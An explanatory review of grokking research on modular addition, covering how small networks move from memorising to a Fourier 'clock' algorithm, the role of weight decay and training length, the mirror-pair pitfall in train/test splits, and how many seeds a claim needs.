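# How Data and Training Incentives Decide Whether a Network Memorises or Learns Modular Addition

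## The task and the two ways to solve it

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, called the modulus, and keeping only the remainder. On a clock face, p is 12, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13 and dividing 13 by 12 leaves 1. Researchers use modular addition to study how neural networks learn. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares the small networks that learn it to the fruit flies of neuroscience, since researchers can train thousands of these networks and then examine their individual connections.

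Only the remainder matters, so the inputs run from 0 to p − 1 and the whole operation fits in a table with p rows and p columns. For p = 5 the table has 25 cells (the three entries in bold will serve as an example further on):

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | **0** |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

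Experiments use larger moduli, usually primes. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 97, which gives 9,409 pairs and 97 possible answers.

A person who looks at the table soon notices that each row repeats the row above it, moved one place to the left. The numerals make this pattern easy to spot, but a network starts without them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, the paper that began this line of research, presented each number to their network as a separate abstract symbol and compared the task to filling in a Sudoku. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked with p = 113 and coded each number as a list of 113 digits, all zeros except for a single 1 whose position identifies the number. In this code, 3 is no closer to 4 than to 90, so the network has to learn any order among the numbers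 from the equations in which they occur.

### What training does

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts from random values and changes them in many small steps. Before training, the researchers pick a share of the table at random. This share is called the training fraction. The pairs in it form the training set, and only they influence the parameters. The remaining pairs form the held-out set, which is used only to measure the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out an advantage of taking both sets from one finite table, which is that a network that fails on the held-out pairs has failed on the same kind of question it was trained on.

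For every pair, the network produces p scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the prediction is right. Accuracy is a poor guide for adjusting parameters, though, because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves it exactly where it was. Training therefore lowers a smoother quantity, the cross-entropy loss. One first turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. The loss on a pair is then the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the right answer:

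loss = −log( e^(logit of the right answer) / sum over all answers of e^(logit) )

The training loss is the average of this over the training set. With 97 answers and equal logits, the loss is log 97, or about 4.57. If the right answer's logit is 5 above each of the others, its probability is 0.61 and the loss is 0.50. If it is 10 above, the probability is 0.996 and the loss is 0.004. The prediction is right in both of these last cases, so accuracy is the same, but the loss is more than a hundred times smaller in the second.

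A network can therefore answer every training pair correctly and still have some loss, so training continues to change it. The easy way to reduce that loss is to make the logits larger. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a typical network gets larger logits from larger parameters.

The overall size of the parameters is the parameter norm: square every parameter, add up the squares and take the square root. (Two parameters with values 3 and 4 have a norm of 5.) Weight decay pushes against growth in the norm by shrinking every parameter a little at each step. Varma and colleagues write it as an extra term in the loss, a constant times half the squared norm, so that the full objective is

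total loss = cross-entropy + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

where α sets how heavily size counts. Many experiments use AdamW, an optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into changes of the parameters) which applies the shrinkage as a separate step. At the settings that Power and colleagues used most of the time, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, AdamW takes a thousandth off every parameter at each step, and a parameter keeps its size only if the cross-entropy keeps pushing it back up.

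### A stored list and a rule

Suppose the training set consists of the three bold entries in the table for p = 5: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. Zhao uses this example to distinguish two methods that both answer these three pairs correctly. The first stores the three answers, so it has no sensible answer for 2 + 4, which is not in the training set. The second adds the numbers modulo 5, so it also gives 2 + 4 = 1.

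The training data allow many more solutions than these two. The table has 22 blank cells, and each could hold any of five symbols, so 5²², or about 2.4 quadrillion, completed tables agree with the training set, and one of them is addition. Pearce and colleagues mention a similar theory for why networks tend to memorise first, which is that there may be many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it. The count is suggestive, but I would not rely on it, because it counts tables, while training searches through parameter values. A given network may produce some tables from a great many parameter settings and others from hardly any.

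Varma and colleagues describe the two solutions as circuits, meaning mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into logits. A memorising circuit gives the right answers only for the training pairs, while a generalising circuit also gives them for unseen pairs. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the generalising circuit represents numbers as sines and cosines and adds them as rotations around a circle. A network can contain both circuits at once, each contributing to the same logits, so describing its solution sometimes means saying how much each circuit contributes.

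Training accuracy cannot show which circuit a network has learned, since both score 100% on the training set by definition. A network can reach a perfect score even when there is no rule to find. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard image-recognition networks reached zero training error on pictures with randomly assigned labels, though their test error was no better than chance. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Power and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. Their networks never generalised on the operation x³ + xy² + y mod 97 within the allotted training time, even with 95% of the table to learn from, and they judged that the networks had just memorised the training data.

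A network with enough capacity to memorise its training answers can still generalise without memorising them first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on half the modular division table. They first measured how much random information such networks can store, and arrived at about 0.785 bits per parameter. They then found that some networks with more than enough capacity to store the training answers generalised straight away, with no detectable phase of memorising.

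Held-out accuracy distinguishes a list from a rule, but a list can also get some held-out pairs right because a + b = b + a. A network whose design ignores the order of its inputs will give 8 + 3 whatever answer it has stored for 3 + 8. The plain layered networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* ignore order because they add the codes of the two numbers together before any other processing. They train on 1,882 pairs, a fifth of the table. If such a network only memorised these pairs, its symmetry alone would let it get about a fifth of the 7,527 held-out pairs right, far above the 1% expected from guessing.

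### The run that gave grokking its name

Power and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), their discovery involved an accident in which the networks trained for much longer than usual. They named the phenomenon "grokking", after a verb for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. Their best-known example is a run on division rather than addition. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

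For a network that receives bare symbols, division is closely related to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one well-chosen number, and dividing two powers means subtracting their exponents. Leaving zero aside, division modulo 97 is therefore subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Power and colleagues confirmed that division and subtraction need about the same amount of data. Addition tended to need less because the order of its inputs does not matter, so the step counts below may not be typical of addition.

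The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. It trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only near 1,000,000. At the team's usual batch of 512 equations per step, a million steps would be more than 100,000 passes through the 4,656 training equations.

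The held-out loss makes the middle of the run look even less promising. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so the network was putting less and less probability on the right answers to unseen questions. The team's standard limit was 100,000 steps. Under that limit, this run would have ended at about the point where generalisation began and been recorded as a case of memorising.

Grokking is a rise in held-out accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. Zhao measures the delay by dividing the number of steps until held-out accuracy passes some threshold by the number until training accuracy passes it. For the division run this ratio is roughly a thousand, though it depends on the threshold. The term refers only to timing, since a network can also learn the rule without any delay. Power and colleagues saw the two accuracy curves rise closer together when the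 training set was larger.

According to the paper's appendix, Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for this run and raised the step limit tenfold to show how late generalisation can begin. Even with no explicit penalty on the size of its parameters, the network moved from a stored list to a rule, which matters for any explanation of the effect.

Later work does not always reflect this. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* justifies its large weight decay by citing earlier work on its "necessity" for grokking on this task. Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer transformers, trained on addition modulo 113, failed to grok without regularisation (weight decay and similar restraints). Their main runs lasted 40,000 steps, less than half of what the division run needed before its held-out accuracy moved, so part of the disagreement may be due to when each team stopped training.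 The networks and tasks also differ. In contrast, the networks in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their parameter norm grew, and Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove for a much simpler model that the delay can occur without it. Weight decay is evidently not required in general, but it may still have a strong effect where it is used. Power and colleagues found that it improved generalisation more than anything else they tried.

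A training incentive is any feature of the objective, optimiser, initialisation (the random starting values) or architecture that favours one solution over another when both fit the training data. The term does not imply that the network has a motive. Weight decay is one example. If two sets of parameters give the same cross-entropy, weight decay gives the one with the smaller norm a lower total loss, and training tends to move towards it if a path exists. The division run had no weight decay, so some other feature of the training must have favoured the rule. The number of training examples is not an incentive in this sense, but it changes what each solution has to fit, and so how strongly an incentive favours one or the other. The question is what determines whether the network ends up with a stored list or a rule when both fit the training pairs equally well.

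## How a network computes a modular sum with sines and cosines

The rule that small networks usually learn for modular addition treats numbers as angles. A clock hand adds hours this way without any division, because a full turn brings it back to where it started. Nanda and colleagues found a calculation of this kind inside a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the addition table for p = 113. They worked it out from the trained network's parameters and named it Fourier multiplication. Later papers call it the clock algorithm.

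### From numbers to angles and back

The network represents each number a as the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 lie in order around a circle. With k = 2, each number lies two places on from the one before, so the sequence goes round twice. Adding p to a number adds k full turns, which brings it back to the same point. Numbers with the same remainder when divided by p therefore share a point, so the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

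The network represents each point by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Writing w for 2πk/p, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the point for the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Compare that point with the point for each possible answer c: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
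4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add the results. The total for c is its logit.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, the cosine in step 3 reaches 1 only if c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 6 has (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives

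cosine: (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

sine: (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. Steps 3 and 4 then produce these scores:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | 1 and 2 added | 1, 2 and 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
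| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 − 0.623 = 0.377 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. Frequency 2 puts those neighbours further away on the circle, and adding it raises the gap to about 1.60. Adding frequency 3 as well gives every wrong answer the same score. There are no other distinct frequencies for p = 7, since 4, 5 and 6 only repeat 3, 2 and 1 in the opposite direction.

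For p = 113 the points lie much closer together, and a single frequency leaves a gap of only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency changes which wrong answer comes second, but not the size of the gap. At frequency 14 the runner-up is 8 away from the right answer, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113. Nanda and colleagues give its score as 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores from the two frequencies puts it far below the right answer.

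A gap of 0.0015 between the right logit and the runner-up is enough for perfect accuracy but leaves a high cross-entropy loss. To widen the gap to 10, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by nearly 6,500. The five frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed give a gap of about 2.4 when weighted equally, so multiplying each cosine by just over 4 would be enough. Larger logits typically require larger parameters, so reaching the same gap incurs a far smaller weight decay penalty with several frequencies than with one.

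### Where the transformer does each step

Most of this is easy for a network. Each number enters as a list of zeros with a single 1, so multiplying by the embedding matrix (the parameters that turn a symbol into a list of 128 values) picks out the column for that number. The columns can hold any function of a, including waves. Steps 3 and 4 only multiply earlier results by fixed numbers such as cos(wc) and add them up, as an ordinary layer of weights does. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which weighting and adding alone cannot do.

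One place where a transformer can form such products is attention, the operation that carries information between positions in the input, in shares that themselves depend on the input. The network had four attention heads, which each do this separately, and it gave its answer at the position of the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues found that every head split its attention almost entirely between a and b. The share that went to a was close to

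0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

with one frequency per head and constants α and β. A head multiplies this share by the values it carries over from a, which are waves too, and so produces products of waves. Two heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two had opposite patterns at frequency 42, which cancelled and left the waves larger but otherwise unchanged. The team's guess is that weight decay had kept the embedding small and the network used these heads to make up for it.

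The remaining products come from the 512 neurons in the layer after attention. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

### The evidence from taking the network apart

Any list of 113 values equals a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, and the Fourier transform finds the size of each wave. Finding waves in a network therefore proves little by itself, since even a network that had only stored its answers would have them. Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find sizeable waves at only six of the 56 frequencies in the embedding. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

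The map from neurons to logits is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns, so it could have up to 113 independent directions. Ten were enough to reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size, so its rank is about 10. These ten directions were the cosine and sine of each of the five key frequencies.

The neurons' outputs along these ten directions show whether the network adds angles. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity in step 2 requires equal coefficients and a minus sign. The network learned the minus sign and coefficients within about 2% of each other, although nobody had built in either. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance.

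There are 113³ logits, about 1.4 million, one for each combination of input pair and possible answer. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with one fitted coefficient, explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% of variance that the sum leaves out was making the network slightly worse on unseen pairs.

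A good fit does not prove that the network relies on what was fitted, so the team also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. At the neuron level, removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). Measuring the loss during training with only the key frequencies kept gives the restricted loss, and measuring it with them removed gives the excluded loss.

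The account is less complete for individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, and less in the other 79. Replacing those 433 neurons' outputs with the formula raised the loss by only 3%.

Four more networks that differed only in their random starting values used the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each. One had 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another had 40, 44 and 53. The choice depends on the starting values, probably because every frequency works equally well when p is prime. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) similarly kept or removed frequencies at p = 31, and the networks it compared also relied on a small set of frequencies.

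### How single neurons add up to the whole

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, point out that this explanation describes the waves that enter and leave the layer of neurons, but not how ReLU turns one into the other. Two-layer networks are a good place to study this because they have no attention, so the neurons have to do all the multiplying.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained such a network with 512 neurons and p = 23. They trained on the complete table in most experiments, so these results concern how the method works, not whether a network learns it instead of memorising. Each neuron has one list of input weights, used for both a and b, and one list of output weights. It adds the input weights for a and b and applies ReLU. For each answer c, it then multiplies the result by the output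 weight for c and adds the product to c's logit.

After training, both lists were almost perfect waves, with one frequency per neuron:

input weight for a = A cos(wa + φ)

output weight for c = B cos(wc + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ measure how far each wave is shifted. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, a relationship called phase alignment. Within each group of neurons that shared a frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle.

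The reason for both is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. With A and B set to 1, the sum inside the neuron is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

which contains only half the angle of a + b. Squaring doubles it, because cos²(x) = ½ + ½ cos(2x), and it doubles the phase as well. Multiplying by the output weight with ψ = 2φ gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of c:

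cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [ cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ) ]

The first term in the brackets is the score from step 3 of the clock algorithm. The phase cancels in this term only because ψ equals 2φ. Any other output phase would shift the peak, and at frequency 1 a mismatch of 1/p of a turn would shift it to a neighbouring answer.

The other two terms are noise. They do depend on φ, so neurons with evenly spread phases cancel each other's noise. In the example with p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, a neuron with frequency 1 and phase 0° gives its highest score to the answer 0. With a phase of 120° the highest score goes to 2, and with 240° it goes to 5. Only the second neuron is right, but adding the three outputs cancels the noise exactly and gives 2 the highest total score. He and colleagues call this majority voting, but the network adds scores instead of counting votes, so the correct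 answer doesn't need a majority.

The argument also works for ReLU, which equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. The half-input terms cancel when the phases are evenly spread, and the absolute value, like the square, doesn't depend on the input's sign. He et al. tested this by replacing ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. It fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers, with the plain input or its cube, which both keep the sign.

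Yip and colleagues reach the same result by treating the neurons as an approximation to an integral. They studied transformers with p = 59 in which attention always gives a and b equal weight, so that again only the neurons can multiply. If there were infinitely many neurons, one for every phase, their total would be

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle. A real network has finitely many neurons, and each supplies one rectangle under the curve. In the main network they examined, the output phases were again almost exactly double the input phases, and they report that the findings held in another 150 transformers.

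The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) in front of the brackets remains even when the noise has gone. It does not change which answer a frequency favours, but it can make that frequency almost useless for some pairs. For 3 and 6 with p = 7 it is 0.05 at frequency 1, 0.81 at frequency 2 and 0.39 at frequency 3. This is a second reason to use several frequencies. He and colleagues prove that with all frequencies equally represented and the phases balanced, the logits are proportional to

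−1 + p/2 (if c is the remainder of a + b) + p/4 (if c is the remainder of 2a) + p/4 (if c is the remainder of 2b)

In the example, the right answer 2 gets 2.5, the answers 5 and 6 get 0.75 because they are the remainders of 12 and 6, and the rest get −1. The false peaks do not reduce accuracy, and a network can make their effect on the loss arbitrarily small by scaling up all its logits. The factor is absent from the clock algorithm and is one mark of a variant called the pizza.

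To test how the spread of frequencies and phases affects the loss, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed size. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all eleven. When they restricted the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing, even with all eleven frequencies.

### Why a neuron settles on one frequency

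At the start of training, a neuron's weights are a random mixture of all frequencies. An analysis by He and colleagues found that each frequency then develops independently of the others if the starting values are small and the neurons square their inputs. A frequency's input and output waves have sizes A and B and phases φ and ψ, and the mismatch between the phases is D = 2φ − ψ. During training, A grows at a rate proportional to 2AB cos(D) and B at a rate proportional to A² cos(D), while D moves towards zero. Larger waves and better aligned ones therefore grow faster. The frequency that happens to start with large waves and a small mismatch outgrows the rest, and the team compares it to a winning lottery ticket.

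This analysis assumes that waves are the right thing to track. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive them from the training data. Each row of the addition table is the previous row shifted by one place, and such a shift changes only a wave's phase. Early in training, the main part of the gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) is built from these shifts, so it acts on each frequency separately. Their networks have separate input weights for a and b, and the output phase approaches the sum of the two input phases. The doubled phase is the special case in which the input phases are equal.

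Other two-layer networks show a similar pattern. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found one frequency per neuron and aligned phases in networks trained on a generalised form of modular addition. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the 18 neurons of a network trained at p = 20 fell into groups by frequency, with phases spread out within each group.

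However, the task and the loss alone do not force a neuron onto one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considers a single ReLU neuron trained on the whole table without weight decay. A random start has a positive probability of falling in a range of values from which the neuron stops responding to any input, and its weights then freeze with their energy spread over many frequencies. An appendix that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited adds a case in which the neuron stays active but memorises one entry of the table. These results do not contradict those for wide networks, because a single neuron could never learn the full table.

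## Setting up a run that can tell the two solutions apart

A run can distinguish a stored list from a rule only if the list does not give the answers to the held-out pairs and training lasts long enough for the rule to appear. Researchers settle both conditions before training, when they choose the modulus, network, split of the table, optimiser, number of steps and number of seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the result depends on those choices.

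Nanda and colleagues used the first recipe below to train the transformer whose sines and cosines they decoded. The other two are the default settings in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, one for a transformer and one for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain layered network.

| | Transformer, p = 113 | Transformer, p = 97 | MLP, p = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3,830 (30%) | 1,882 (20%) | 1,882 (20%) |
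| Layers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Width | 128 | 512 | 256 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW | SGD with momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Steps | 40,000 | 400,000 to 800,000 | 400,000 to 800,000 |
| Seeds | 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

All three recipes use the whole training set at every step, so each step is one epoch (one pass through the training set).

### Modulus and network

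The modulus sets the size of the table and the accuracy of random guessing. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs and guessing gets 0.9% right, while with p = 10 there are 100 pairs and guessing gets 10% right. Small tables can also give unsteady results. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained on 70% of the table for p = 20 and saw test accuracy reach 100% and then fall, so they switched to 80%. A prime modulus also avoids frequencies that cannot tell some numbers apart. With p = 20, for example, a wave at frequency 4 repeats every 5 numbers, so it has the same value at 2 and 7.

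The choice of network is harder to assess. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* measured the delay between 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy for several designs. Four of five two-layer MLPs generalised within 400,000 steps, but none of the five four-layer MLPs did. Three of five eight-layer networks generalised, but these were twice as wide and had residual connections (which add a block's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network). The paper concludes that deeper networks need this kind of stabilisation.

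Its other results suggest that the more likely cause was weight decay that was too strong for a network of that width. The four-layer MLPs never reached 99% on the training set either, so they had not even memorised it. A four-layer MLP with twice the width, a quarter of the weight decay and three times the learning rate generalised in all five runs without residual connections. The paper gives the same explanation when it returns to this setting in a later experiment.

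That experiment compared three activation functions, the functions neurons apply to their inputs: ReLU, GELU (a smoothed ReLU) and tanh (an S-shaped curve). In the narrow four-layer MLP, GELU generalised in none of five runs, ReLU in two and tanh in three. In the wide one, GELU generalised in all five after a mean delay of 45,600 steps, ReLU in all five after 196,800, and tanh in only two, after 188,000. The ranking depends on the other settings, so no activation function is best in general. The mean delays leave out runs that never generalised, which makes settings with many failures look better than they are. Tanh's mean delay in the wide MLP is shorter than ReLU's, for example, even though three of its five runs never generalised.

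The evidence slightly favours MLPs over transformers. In a first comparison with five seeds each, the mean delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP. The team then chose the best weight decay for each network from three-seed trials, ran five seeds at those values and got 50,800 and 26,800. The paper calls this ratio of 1.90 its definitive comparison. However, the transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps, so the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce it. The MLP was also faster on modular multiplication, at 24,800 steps against 35,200, but this adds only a little evidence because the two tasks are nearly the same for a network that receives symbols with no numerical meaning. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

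### The mirror-pair trap

With p = 113 and a training fraction of 30%, the usual random split leaves 8,939 held-out pairs. Each answer is correct for 113 pairs, of which about 34 are in the training set. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) puts the chance that at least one answer has no training pair below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Such a split treats 3 + 8 and its mirror image, 8 + 3, as different pairs, so if one is held out, there is a 30% chance that the other is in the training set. Only the 113 doubles, such as 4 + 4, have no mirror image. On average, about 2,660 of the 8,939 held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A network that ignores the order of its inputs can answer all of these from memorised training pairs, so it scores about 30% on the held-out set without doing any arithmetic.

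One run in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* shows the effect in a two-layer MLP that ignores the order of its inputs by design. The network fitted the training set by step 1,000, but its held-out accuracy then stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps, until it generalised around step 33,000. That accuracy almost exactly matches the 19.8% of held-out pairs expected to have a mirror in training, although the paper describes it as near chance.

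Transformers usually receive a code for each position, so they can tell 3 + 8 from 8 + 3, but they may learn to ignore the difference. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that, under standard training, a network did not learn to treat a + b and b + a alike until it grokked. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) instead describes three stages: networks memorise, then acquire symmetries such as a + b = b + a, and only then arrange the numbers geometrically. If symmetry comes first, a network can answer held-out sums whose reverses it has memorised, so held-out accuracy can climb to about the training fraction before the network can add.

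A split described as "disjoint" can still put a pair in the test set and its mirror in training. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses what it calls a disjoint-pair split to prevent networks from memorising pairs. It shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs for p = 97 and puts half in each set, so about half of the test pairs have their mirror in training.

A split by unordered pairs avoids the trap:

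1. List each pair once, whatever its order. This gives p(p + 1)/2 pairs, or 6,441 for p = 113.
2. Choose the training fraction from this list at random.
3. Put both orders of each chosen pair in the training set, and both orders of every other pair in the held-out set.

A stored list now does no better than guessing on the held-out set, even in a network that ignores order. The task also becomes harder at the same training fraction. A random 30% of ordered pairs includes at least one order of 51% of the unordered pairs, because the chance of missing both orders is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Under the new split, a 30% training set covers only 30% of the unordered pairs. Training fractions from the two kinds of split are not directly comparable.

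Salah and Yevick removed the mirrors in another way, by keeping only pairs whose second number was at least as large as the first. With p = 53 and half of the remaining pairs used for training, test accuracy peaked at 85%. Raising p to 75, which restored the original number of examples, improved accuracy, but not to 100%. Training on 80% of the pairs at p = 53 did make the network generalise. Losing the mirrors may not account for all of this apparently large effect, because the network has separate input weights for the first and second number, and some numbers now rarely appear first. For example, 52 appears first only in 52 + 52, so if that pair is held out, the network never sees 52 in first place during training. Keeping both orders together, as in the steps above, avoids this problem.

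One can also keep the usual split, so that results stay comparable with earlier work, and score held-out pairs separately according to whether their mirror is in the training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) did this when testing whether small transformers can generalise while their training loss is not falling. At p = 61, all ten runs met the criteria on the pairs without a mirror in training, but only five also met them on all held-out pairs. Pairs with a mirror in training probably make accuracy start rising too early for the test. With a split that kept each training pair together with its mirror, nine of ten runs passed.

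### Optimiser and training budget

Weight decay values mean little unless you know the optimiser. AdamW rescales the gradient for each parameter and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) does not, so the values of 1 and 0.002 in the table of recipes are on different scales. The learning rate matters too, since Power and colleagues' networks generalised only when it was within a roughly tenfold range.

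Whether a network counts as having failed to generalise depends on how many steps it was trained for. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, three of the five two-layer MLPs reached 99% held-out accuracy between steps 22,000 and 34,000, a fourth reached it at step 212,000, and the fifth had not reached it when training stopped at step 400,000. The success rate is therefore three in five with a limit of 40,000 steps and four in five with a limit of 400,000, and it is unknown whether the fifth network would have generalised in a longer run. In the first architecture comparison, all five transformers generalised, but only two did so within the 40,000 steps that Nanda and colleagues allowed. Nanda and colleagues' own networks, which were trained on more of the table, generalised after about 10,000 steps.

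A fixed limit on training steps can also distort comparisons. Networks with less data or weaker weight decay tend to generalise later, so the limit cuts off more of their runs and makes slow networks look unable to generalise. Power and colleagues raised their usual limit of 100,000 steps to 500,000 when they measured how long generalisation takes. Long runs of such small networks take little time. One 400,000-step MLP run took about ten minutes on a laptop graphics card.

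Stopping late can also mislead, because a network can lose what it has learned. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained ten two-block transformers with an unusual optimiser. All ten reached 99% held-out accuracy, but six ended training below that level. The whole accuracy curve is therefore more informative than its peak or final value. When a run does not generalise, one also needs to know whether it fitted the training set, since the failed four-layer MLPs did not.

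### How many seeds a claim needs

Even with every setting fixed, some runs generalise and others do not, so *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured the fraction of runs that grokked across many seeds. It used a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Its makers had pretrained the transformer on a little web text, and Ootani trained it further on sums modulo 10, written out as text, with 80 of the 100 pairs in the training set. A run counted as a success if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%.

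Ootani trained with 300 seeds on one processor thread and again on four, changing nothing else. The number of threads alters the order in which the computer adds up long lists of numbers, and so the rounding errors, but not the intended calculation. The outcome flipped for 49 seeds, or 16%. Seed 57, for example, fell from 80% held-out accuracy to 0%, while seed 132 rose from 25% to 100%. The totals were still close, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four, a difference well within chance. Moving from a processor to a graphics card flipped 19 of 100 seeds and changed the number of successes from 86 to 85.

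Ootani's earlier results had suggested that changing the thread count cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and that graphics cards suppressed grokking. Both effects disappeared once Ootani compared enough seeds in pairs.

The mirror-pair trap makes it uncertain how many of the successful networks could add. With 80 of 100 pairs in training, about 73% of the held-out pairs should have their mirror in the training set, so a network that memorised the training pairs and ignored the order of the two numbers could pass the 70% threshold. The held-out set has only 20 pairs, so each one changes the score by five percentage points. Ootani repeated the counts with thresholds of 60% and 80% and found that changing the thread count caused between 45 and 62 flips, so the sensitivity to rounding does not depend on the exact threshold.

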